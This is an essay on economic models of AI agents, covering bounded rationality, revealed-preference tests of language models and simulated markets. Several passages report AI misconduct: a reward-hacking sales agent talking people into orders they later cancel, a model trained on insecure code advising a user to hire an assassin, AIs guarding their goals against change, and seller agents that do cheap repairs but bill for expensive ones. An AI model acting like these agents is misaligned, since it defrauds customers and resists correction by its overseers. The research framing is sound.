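So far we have assumed that agents can work out whatever they need. Real agents can't, and more computing power helps less than one might expect. Suppose an AI must decide which of 60 projects to fund, and the value of each depends on which others it funds. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. If one machine has just enough time to check them all, a machine a million times faster could handle only 80 projects in the same time. With 300 projects, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods can often avoid checking most combinations, but for many problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly.

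Parkes himself expected AIs to fall short of full rationality for this reason. In Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a 2015 interview, he gave the example of poker. Researchers had just found an essentially perfect strategy, but it had taken decades and worked only for a restricted two-player version. AIs have since beaten professionals at larger versions without solving them. Parkes thought *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories.

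A superintelligence could probably predict people well, but predicting other superintelligences would be harder because they would be as complicated as it is and would be trying to predict it in turn. More capable AIs would also have more capable rivals to reason about.

Economists can include the cost of thinking in a model. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes one in which an agent starts with default probabilities of choosing each option and pays to move away from them. In a simple version, the agent maximises

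expected utility − λ × D

Here D measures how far its final probabilities are from the defaults (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and λ is the price of thinking. Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the agent would otherwise pick at random. The best probability of choosing the better option is then

p = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

If λ is 1, the agent picks the better option about 73% of the time. It could think enough to be sure of the right choice, but its payoff minus the effort of thinking would then be only 0.31, less than the 0.5 it gets by guessing. If λ falls to 0.1, the agent makes a mistake only about once in 22,000 choices. But if the options differ by just 0.01, the same agent picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. On this model, a superintelligence would look almost perfectly rational in high-stakes choices but quite careless in low-stakes ones.

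In 1995, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality for agents with limited computing power. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that its machine could run in the same environment. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a boundedly optimal agent can still make wrong decisions.

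Suppose a trading opportunity is worth €100 at first and loses €10 of its value every second. A careful program finds the best trade in 8 seconds and earns €20. A rough one finds a trade worth €10 less than the best in half a second and earns €85, so on this machine the rough program is better. On a machine 16 times faster, the careful program needs half a second and earns €95, while the rough one earns just under €90. The best way to behave therefore depends on the machine's speed, even when the goal and the market stay the same.

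A boundedly optimal agent is harder to predict than a rational one, because an economist must know what machine it runs on and what programs are possible, as well as what it wants and believes. A real AI may not even be boundedly optimal, since its developers would have to find the best program among an enormous number of candidates. Naudé nevertheless expects AIs to come closer to the economic ideal than people do, because they have more computing power and can unlearn their biases.

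### Optimising an unknown goal

Hadfield and Koh resist relabelling the people in existing models as AIs, mainly because "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They accept that developers build AIs to optimise, which makes the relabelling tempting.

After a language model's initial training on text, developers train it further, often by rewarding the answers they want, but they can't write a reward that covers every situation. Hadfield and Koh compare this to an employment contract, which also can't say what the worker should do in every case. Suppose a developer rewards a sales agent for each order it brings in. The agent might learn to find people who want the product, or to talk people into orders that they later cancel. If cancellations don't affect the reward, both habits score equally well in training, but they lead to very different markets.

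Training a model on one task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks in ways its developers didn't expect. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into code. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. An economist who knew only what the researchers had rewarded would have been unlikely to predict that suggestion.

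This problem remains even if Omohundro is right, because an AI can consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended. He expected AIs to protect their goals from change, which would at least keep those goals stable. But he allowed an exception for an agent that gives itself a taste for revenge and shows this to others to deter them from harming it. Hadfield and Koh likewise suggest that an AI might change its preferences during a game because doing so better serves its current goals. The utility function would then be partly a result of the game, whereas economists usually take it as given.

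Their other reasons are more practical. Some experiments find that language models choose much as expected-utility theory predicts, but other research casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. Results for today's models also may not hold for later ones. The models were also trained on economics textbooks, so they may partly be imitating the agents described there. Hadfield and Koh add that researchers know little about whether AIs have stable beliefs or what AIs believe about others' beliefs, and predictions in game theory often depend on both.

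Small differences between AIs and people can also grow when many agents interact. Suppose 10,000 AI shoppers each misjudge a product's value, typically by €10. If their errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the average error is typically about 10 cents, and the market price hardly moves. If the shoppers all run on the same model and make the same error, the average is still off by €10. An economist who tested one shopper would know the size of its errors but couldn't tell which of these markets to expect.

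### Small worlds and large worlds

Naudé questions where expected-utility theory applies, using a distinction from Savage, who extended the theory to agents that supply their own probabilities. Savage thought his theory suited small worlds, where an agent can list everything that might happen and decide in advance what to do in each case. In a large world, the agent has to leave some decisions until the situation arises.

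Naudé argued that the AIs of 2022 operated in small worlds, since each did a narrow task such as running a search engine. He concluded that the economist's "mythical agent" described them fairly well, and that they were in no urgent danger of pursuing goals at odds with ours. His premise no longer holds up well, because by 2025, as Hadfield and Koh describe, companies were building agents for much more open-ended work.

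His distinction now counts against the model. An AI that bids for advertising space knows what is for sale, how the auction works and how much it can spend, so an economist can reasonably treat it as maximising expected utility. An AI that runs a company among other superintelligences can't list the products its rivals will invent, because describing them in enough detail would amount to inventing them. Greater intelligence would let it foresee more, but it would also let its rivals invent more.

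## How consistent are the choices of present AI systems?

Most tests of AI rationality use small worlds, where a researcher lists the options and the system picks one. The researcher can check whether the choices are consistent without knowing the system's preferences. Economists have long studied shoppers this way, using only the prices they faced and what they bought.

### Testing choices without knowing the goal

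Suppose an agent has €10 to spend on two goods. When the first good costs €2 a unit and the second €1, it buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. When the prices are swapped, it buys 2 of the first and 4 of the second. At the first prices, it could have bought the second bundle for €8, so its choice reveals that it prefers the first bundle. At the second prices, the first bundle would also have cost €8, but the agent chose the second. Economists say that each bundle is revealed preferred to the other. No utility function fits both choices if the agent would always like a little more of something.

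The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an agent's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that an agent whose choices satisfy GARP can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data. But many utility functions may fit those choices, so passing doesn't reveal exactly what the agent wants.

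Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly an agent fails. An alternative counts as available only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the agent spent €10 each time and each rejected bundle cost €8, so the index is 0.8. An agent with no contradictions scores 1. Economists often take a score of 0.8 to mean that the agent wasted up to a fifth of its budget, but some dispute this interpretation.

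A high score means little if the test was easy. If the agent in the example had divided its money at random, it would have contradicted itself only by spending more than two thirds on the more expensive good both times. A random agent would therefore pass this test eight times out of nine. Researchers can make the test harder by adding goods and budgets. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870.

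### Early results

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, its average index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. But it chose between only two goods and had relatively few budgets, so we can't compare this score directly with the 0.870.

Other researchers tested whether models could answer economics problems correctly. In 2024, Raman and colleagues tested models on problems about expected utility and games. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing, according to Hadfield and Koh. In a 2025 test of microeconomics without strategic interaction, almost all the models scored barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems.

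These results are for older models. They don't contradict GPT-3.5's high score, because an agent can be consistent and still get things wrong. For example, a firm that always picks the cheapest way to advertise is consistent but may not make much profit. An agent may also solve every textbook problem and still choose inconsistently when no option is correct.

### Twelve models choose a portfolio

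*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices of this last kind. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected yearly return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their calculations. The other five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

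Before a language model outputs a letter, it calculates a score for every possible next piece of text. At the setting Buchanan and Foster chose, its odds of answering A rather than B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(u_A − u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the scores of the two letters. The economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula in the 1970s for people whose choices are partly random, with utilities in place of scores. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of the open-weight models directly. For the proprietary models, they mostly repeated each question and counted the answers. They also swapped the portfolios between A and B, which let them subtract any preference for a letter.

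After this correction, the models looked rational in several ways. All twelve favoured portfolios with both a higher return and less risk. Their preferences were also mostly transitive. Eleven passed the transitivity test in at least 95.7% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 85.7%, while an agent choosing by coin toss would pass about half the time.

The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which is about gambles rather than menus of options. The index for this test is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change threefold. It ranged from 0.92 for Llama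 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4, and both Claude models scored about 0.5.

A threefold drop in the odds of a model choosing portfolio A over B may not change which one it usually picks. If the model chose A in 90% of the cases where it picked one of the two, the odds fall from 9 to 3, and it still chooses A in 75% of them. If it chose A in only 60% of those cases, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and it chooses A in only a third of them.

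Position also mattered most in close decisions. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one of the letters, which is harmless because the result is the same either way. Among the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio had a better return and less risk. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were equally good by the model's own estimated preferences. The model's owner loses little in any one close decision, but a seller who controls the order of the options could win many of them.

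### Attitudes to risk

To measure how the models weighed risk against return, Buchanan and Foster assumed a utility of

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. An agent with a β of 0 cares only about expected return, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

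This range is wide enough to change which portfolio an agent chooses. Suppose a safe portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a risky one has 14% and 35%. An agent with a β of 0.0031 values the safe portfolio at 7.1 and the risky one at 9.6, so it chooses the risky one. With a β of 0.0114, the values are 4.7 and −2.2, and it chooses the safe one. Risk aversion varied between developers and between models from the same developer. Google's Gemma 2, for example, had a β of 0.0079, while its Gemma 4 had a β of 0.0045.

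The wording of the question could matter as much as the model. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a compact list, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which took it from clearly cautious to almost indifferent to risk. To predict a model's investments from its risk aversion, an economist therefore needs to know how its owner will phrase the request.

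The owner can also change the model itself. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B (trained them further on a narrow task), aiming for a β of 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. On portfolios that were not in the training data, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training also penalised choices that depended on position or on irrelevant options. Both copies came to treat identical portfolios almost equally, but the index for irrelevant options improved in only one and fell from 0.92 to 0.80 in the other.

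The experiment covered one small model and one type of choice. If the method works more widely, risk attitudes in an economy of AIs will depend partly on what owners choose to install, so they will be hard to predict from the default attitudes of today's models.

### Reasoning before choosing

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and found that the models met them more often when they reasoned first.

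They then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. Given a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble for a larger one, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. It also showed little loss aversion, the human tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

But the model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. An agent can justify one such choice by believing that the unknown chance is below 50%. If it makes the same choice both when the unknown bet pays if an event happens and when it pays if the event doesn't happen, it would have to believe that both chances are below 50%, which is inconsistent because they must add up to 100%.

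The model's attitude to risk was also easy to change. It turned down almost every gamble when prompted to feel afraid, but accepted more gambles when prompted to feel angry, including some that were worth less on average than the sure amount.

Without such prompts, Qwen3-4B was nearly indifferent to risk, while the models in the portfolio experiment were risk averse. Reasoning may not explain this difference, because the tasks also differed. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before choosing a portfolio, all four remained risk averse, and their position bias became stronger.

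### Do models have stable values?

Choosing consistently may be easier with portfolios and gambles because they have numbers attached. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of statements about many kinds of outcomes. They concluded that the models had coherent preferences, which a utility function could describe, and that larger models were more coherent. Hadfield and Koh report that, in the same year, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences.

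In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim on newer models. They took 100 of the statements Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by changing one feature. For example, the versions of a statement about a new hospital might describe increasingly good care. Each model then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

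Across 16 set-ups, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases on average. But when they compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the more desirable one 97.3% of the time. So a model might prefer the better of two hospitals when comparing them directly, but choose it over a new school less often than it chose the worse one.

The test is strict because one small reversal anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a reversal, only about 61% of cases would pass. But it is also lenient, since a model passes if its choices don't change at all from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its choices changed unusually little. It had also written the versions of the statements, which may have helped it.

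Reasoning usually raised the score, as the results for six models show:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that coherence grows with size, but it is not decisive because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

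I think both sides of the 2025 dispute were partly right. The models didn't answer at random. For about 95% of the statements, a version's desirability helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back from their statistical model. That may be enough for an economist who only wants to predict the average choice of many copies of a model, but it isn't enough for a theory that needs each agent to have an exact ranking.

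Consistency also varied by subject. Models without reasoning passed in 68% of cases about lives and species, but in only 38% of cases about personal freedom and 40% of cases about religion. With reasoning, the pass rate for lives and species rose to 89%, while the rates for personal freedom and religion hardly changed. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. Another possibility is that the models have gaps in their preferences on these subjects, and forcing them to choose can make those gaps look like errors.

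### Consistent beliefs

A rational agent also needs consistent beliefs, and researchers can check for consistency without waiting to see whether predictions come true. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain. If it acts on these numbers, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays €1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays €1 if it doesn't. It then spends €1.10 and gets back €1 whatever the weather. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent can avoid such guaranteed losses if and only if its stated probabilities fit the laws of probability.

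Andrews describes several studies in which language models failed tests of this kind. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues found that even models that reasoned at length made many contradictory forecasts, and that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. In 2026, Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities models stated did not fully explain their decisions, so an economist can't predict a model's choices just by asking what it believes. Andrews found no study that had used a revealed-preference test to check whether a model's choices fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

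Andrews proposes that developers use such tests in training. They could generate many budgets and bets, then penalise a model for inconsistent choices, without having to decide which preferences it should have. He reports no experiments on this, and a model might learn to be consistent only on problems like those in its training. Buchanan and Foster tested their fine-tuned models on new portfolios, but not on other kinds of decision.

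### From single choices to long projects

These experiments gave models short lists of options and mostly recorded separate answers. Buchanan and Foster started a new session for each question so one answer couldn't affect the next. An AI agent that works for weeks has to find its own options, and it makes each decision after reading messages and notes that have built up since it started.

An AI system's choices could be unstable over time, since even a change of role in the prompt can affect them. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) much less often when the prompt told them to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

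Suppose the agent that must turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling online begins with bold investments, but becomes very cautious in the second week after reading an alarming message from a supplier. Each day's choices, taken separately, might satisfy GARP, even though the agent has abandoned a plan that needed several more weeks of risk-taking. An economist could compare its choices across the two weeks, but would have to work out whether the message had changed its goal or only its beliefs. If the supplier's warning was true, caution may have been the best way to pursue the original goal.

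## Can a market work when its traders are not rational?

An agent that changes course halfway through a project is hard to predict, but a whole market of such agents may be easier, because some of the best-known results in economics hold even when everyone chooses at random.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker described consumers who ignore their preferences and are equally likely to pick any combination of goods that uses up their budget. Suppose each consumer has €100 for bread and other things. At €1 a loaf, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and the average is 50. At €2 nobody can buy more than 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls as the price rises, as economists expect of rational shoppers. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* follows this model into later experiments.

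A single random shopper buys more bread at the higher price than at the lower one a quarter of the time, so his purchases are a poor guide to how price affects demand. With 10,000 such shoppers, though, the average purchase at €1 will typically be within 0.3 loaves of 50. Demand falls at the higher price because people can afford less, whatever their reasons for buying.

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) quotes this line but warns that a downward-sloping demand curve doesn't show that the market is efficient. If shoppers choose at random, one who dislikes bread may take home 90 loaves while another who loves it takes home 5.

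### Rational people with unruly demand

Becker assumed that each shopper has a fixed sum to spend. In a whole economy, people earn their income by selling things, so a change in prices also changes how much they can spend. Demand for a good can then rise when its price rises, even if everyone is rational.

Suppose a farmer owns 10 sacks of corn and a weaver owns 10 rolls of cloth. Each has a taste for their own product. The farmer wants two sacks for every roll, and the weaver wants two rolls for every sack. Cloth costs €1 a roll. The amount of corn they want then depends on its price as follows:

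| Price of a sack | Farmer wants | Weaver wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| €1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| €2 | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Total demand for corn rises with its price, because a higher price makes the farmer richer, and he keeps more of his corn. The market clears at €1, where the two traders together want exactly the 10 sacks that exist. But if the price rises above €1, they want more corn than there is, which pushes the price up further.

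The pair also violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a consistency test that each of them would pass alone. Together they choose 10.5 sacks and 9 rolls at €2, and 9 sacks and 10.5 rolls at €0.50. They fail the test because at either price they could have afforded the other combination and had money left over.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that this problem is general. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, rational individuals can produce market demand of almost any shape. Market demand must still meet a few restrictions, such as staying the same when every price and income doubles, but these don't ensure that an economy has only one equilibrium or that prices will move towards it.

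So making AIs more rational wouldn't guarantee stable prices. Giving them the same tastes would help more. If all consumers divide their budgets between goods in the same proportions, however rich they are, total demand behaves like that of one rational consumer. Copies of a single AI might meet this condition, but not if their owners have them buy different things.

### Random traders who name their own prices

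Becker's shoppers take prices as given. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts an exchange in which the economist Israel Kirzner objected to this. According to Econlib, he argued that not everyone in a market can be a price-taker, so at least some people must be acting with a purpose.

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a double auction with computerised traders that chose their prices at random. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Almost all of the world's major financial markets work this way, according to *Exploring Narrative Economics* (2020). Each buyer had a limit, the most it could pay without making a loss, and drew its bids at random from the prices below it. Each seller drew its asks at random from the prices above its own limit. The limits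 prevented losses, but the traders were not programmed to seek a profit.

These markets came close to full allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieves. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) describes their scores as virtually indistinguishable from those of people in comparable markets. Gode and Sunder also tested random traders that were free to trade at a loss. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), Gode and Sunder concluded that high efficiency comes from the auction itself and requires no intelligence.

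A simple example shows how random offers could have this effect. If the best ask is $2.00, a buyer who bids at random between zero and a limit of $3.25 has a 38% chance of reaching it with each bid. The chance is 11% for a buyer with a limit of $2.25 and zero for one with a limit of $1.75. Deals therefore happen fairly quickly and tend to go to the buyers who value the item most.

The random traders did worse than people on another measure, profit dispersion, which is how much each trader's profit differs from its equilibrium profit. A random seller may sell an item for $1.10 when others are getting $2.00. This doesn't reduce the total gains, because the buyer gets what the seller gave up, but it would matter a good deal to the seller's owner.

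### Language models in Smith's market

If traders this simple can make a market efficient, language models should be able to do so easily. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment. Smith assigned people to be buyers or sellers and told each person only their own price limit. Over a few rounds of a double auction, prices settled close to the equilibrium, though nobody had enough information to calculate it.

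Struski and colleagues used 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a limit between $0.75 and $3.25, in steps of 25 cents. Everyone could trade one item per round. Supply equals demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades. If the six buyers with the highest limits trade with the six sellers with the lowest, the gains are

(3.25 − 0.75) + (3.00 − 1.00) + (2.75 − 1.25) + (2.50 − 1.50) + (2.25 − 1.75) + (2.00 − 2.00) = $7.50

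Prices don't appear in this sum because they only determine how each pair divides its gain. Efficiency depends on who trades. If a buyer with a limit of $1.75 gets an item instead of the buyer with a limit of $3.25, the total falls by $1.50 and efficiency drops to 0.8.

Struski and colleagues ran ten markets per model, each with 22 copies of that model and five rounds. They also measured price dispersion, the typical distance of prices from $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00.

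| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.72 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.79 | 0.91 | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | – | – | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 |

The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best. In the last round it captured about $6.83 of the possible $7.50, while the larger GPT-5.4 captured about $5.03. It was also the only model whose prices moved fairly steadily towards the equilibrium of $2.00, but they were still typically 23 cents away at the end, compared with 7 cents for Smith's human traders. Struski and colleagues give no efficiency figures for Smith's traders, so the comparison with people rests only on prices from a single group.

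The larger models lost so much because they held out for better prices. Most offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, and if the best bid was $1.00 and the best ask $3.00, closing the gap one cent at a time would take about 200 turns for a single trade. GPT-5.4's traders held out the longest. They mostly waited until the gap was almost zero and completed only two to four trades per round on average. Gemini's traders accepted offers when the gap was about 50 cents.

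An owner would not want an agent to hold out like this. Suppose a buyer can make a profit of 50 cents now or wait for a price one cent better. Waiting raises the expected profit only if the risk of missing the deal is below about 2%. In GPT-5.4's markets the risk was clearly much higher, since sometimes half or more of the equilibrium trades never took place. The traders could see the record of earlier rounds, but they did not learn to settle sooner.

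They could also be strangely generous. When the other side of the market had made the first offer, GPT-5.4's traders almost always opened at their own limit, the price at which a trade would earn them nothing. A buyer could have started lower and raised its bid later. GPT-5.4 mini showed something like the reverse pattern in some runs. Its buyers also behaved differently from its sellers. Nearly 40% of its buyers' improved bids rose by more than 25 cents, while over 90% of its sellers' improved asks fell by one cent. The two roles were symmetric, so a rational trader would have had no reason to treat them differently.

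The instructions may have encouraged some of the haggling. They told each agent to get the best possible price and maximise its profit, and they mentioned an unspecified cap on the number of orders. A longer round might have produced more trades. An exchange could also require every offer to beat the last by at least 10 cents, so that a $2 gap would close within 20 offers, but Struski and colleagues did not test this.

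They also warn that the experiment was not a test of scale, because it compared only two sizes of model from one company, and the models may differ in more than size. OpenAI and Google have both announced newer models since. The result still shows that a double auction doesn't make every kind of trader efficient. It also complicates the search for collusion between pricing agents, because the agents may set high prices only because they are bad at reaching the equilibrium.

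Economic theory doesn't yet fully explain why people do better. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) may be the first paper to give a theoretical explanation of why prices converge in these experiments. It proves that the prices and holdings that repeated auctions keep returning to are competitive equilibria, after accounting for wealth that changes hands along the way. But the proof assumes that traders bid exactly what an item is worth to them. Real traders shade their bids to get a better price, and GPT-5.4 did so to an extreme.

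### Bubbles

Smith's traders knew what an item was worth to them. But the value of a share depends partly on what someone else will pay for it later, so mistaken beliefs can reinforce themselves.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into a simulated market that earlier researchers had used with people. Six traders forecast the price of a share over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per period, while cash earned 5% interest. The current price was

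price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth (3/0.05). But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a forecast that is far too high looks almost right.

Rationality alone doesn't determine the price here, because even perfectly rational traders could produce a bubble. If the price is 80 and everyone expects 81, their forecasts come true, and they keep coming true as long as the excess over 60 grows by 5% per period.

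When all six traders used the same model, the results varied widely by model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, prices stayed at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Four models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced one in every run, and a fifth did in 40% of runs. The other seven produced no bubbles, but their prices didn't fit the rational theory either. Human traders had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

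Most of the models' bubbles grew too fast to be rational. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability to form a bubble, because it must notice that price rises are accelerating and project them forward. The most capable models, they suggest, work out the correct value instead. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning switched on, so reasoning made the market less stable here, even though it often makes a model's separate choices more consistent.

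Capable models did not always calm a market either. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets, each with the same six models. Only two of those models had formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half the runs, although only the random seed differed between them. Some bubbles began late, so an observer could not have assumed that a market that was calm for its first 25 periods would stay calm.

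Another test placed one capable model among five Qwen3-14B traders. A trader who keeps forecasting 60 does very badly in this group, because if the other five forecast 1,000, the price is about 806 and the sixth earns nothing. Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60 but soon tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 535 per period, against 388 for the Qwen traders beside it, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini made the same switch more cautiously, which reduced the swings but earned it only 320. Gemini resembled a player in Nagel's guessing game who chooses 25 rather than 0. It did well by predicting its actual opponents, although a perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300.

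*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a different market, in which 20 agents submitted orders for a share worth 14. The study tested 14 models, many of them older. On average, the agents expected recent price rises to continue. An extra 10% on the last period's return raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, as human investors often do. Unlike people, they acted strongly on their forecasts, so their errors directly affected the price.

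The size of the mispricing depended on the model. With DeepSeek V3 the price stayed almost exactly at 14, while with Llama 3.1 70B it was typically off by about 11. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, it was off by only about 0.2. The mispricing also depended on the market. With GPT-4o Mini the price was off by about 10 in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, but in Saxena and colleagues' experiment it peaked, on average, only 58% above the correct value. An economist therefore can't assume that a model tested in one market will behave the same way in another.

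Ouyang and Sui made bubbles smaller with prompts that discouraged particular biases, and larger with prompts that encouraged them. But in both experiments an agent could find the correct value by dividing the dividend by the interest rate. Traders can't do this for a real company's shares, because nobody knows its future dividends.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

A car owner often can't tell whether a repair the mechanic recommends is necessary, and may not know afterwards which repair the garage carried out. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market like this with GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Four customers each had a problem that was equally likely to be large or small, and only the four sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A working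 repair was worth $10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth $1.60.

If all sellers are honest, each customer brings an average gain of $6, or $24 for the group. In a single round with no rules, most of these markets collapsed. Sellers whose prompt gave them no objective, or told them to maximise their own payoff, always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one, and the customers stayed away.

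Erlei and Meub then required sellers to charge for the repair they actually did, which in theory lets customers protect themselves by comparing profit margins. Sellers with no stated objective asked about $4 for the cheap repair and $7 for the expensive one, giving them margins of $2 and $1, so they would always do the cheap one. The customer could then expect only ½ × 10 − 4 = $1, less than from staying away, yet every customer came. Self-interested sellers asked about $5 and $9. Their margins were equal, so they had no reason to cheat, and an honest one would have left the customer with $3 on average, but no customers came. The customers seem to have looked at how high the prices were and ignored the sellers' incentives.

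A liability rule requiring sellers to fix the problem brought every customer into the market. Sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from customers to sellers. The rule worked even though customers had not learned to read the sellers' incentives. It resembles a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidders can do well without guessing what their rivals are thinking.

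Repeated dealings helped less than the theory of cooperation might suggest. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and nearly all customers came, but self-interested sellers kept cheating. When customers could recognise individual sellers, and so punish cheats by going elsewhere, total income fell from about $15 per round to under $10. The customers earned $55 between them over the whole game, when they could have had $102 by staying at home. When sellers had no stated objective, making them recognisable raised total income. In theory, fraud is expected here, because everyone knew that round 16 was the last. But these customers mostly failed to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment couldn't discipline sellers.

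Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff of both sides hardly cheated, but they set prices so low that they lost money, which few owners would accept. Erlei and Meub tested only one model, but the problem also arises outside artificial repairs. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) had agents buy and sell real tasks such as data analysis, and found gains from trade along with persistent trouble over payment.

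### Errors that don't cancel

Becker's argument depends on averaging over many shoppers whose choices are independent. Hadfield and Koh give a similar condition for AIs that shop on people's behalf. The AIs' mistakes don't distort prices if the market is so large that no single consumer can move the price, and if the mistakes are independent and average to zero. Even then, the person who gets the wrong product is worse off.

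Suppose the mistakes don't average out because all 11 buyers in Smith's market run on the same model and overvalue the item by 50 cents. The equilibrium price rises from $2.00 to $2.25. The same six buyers and six sellers can still trade, so efficiency stays at 100%. But the buyers' true gains fall from $3.75 to $2.25 and the sellers gain the difference, which a check of efficiency alone would miss.

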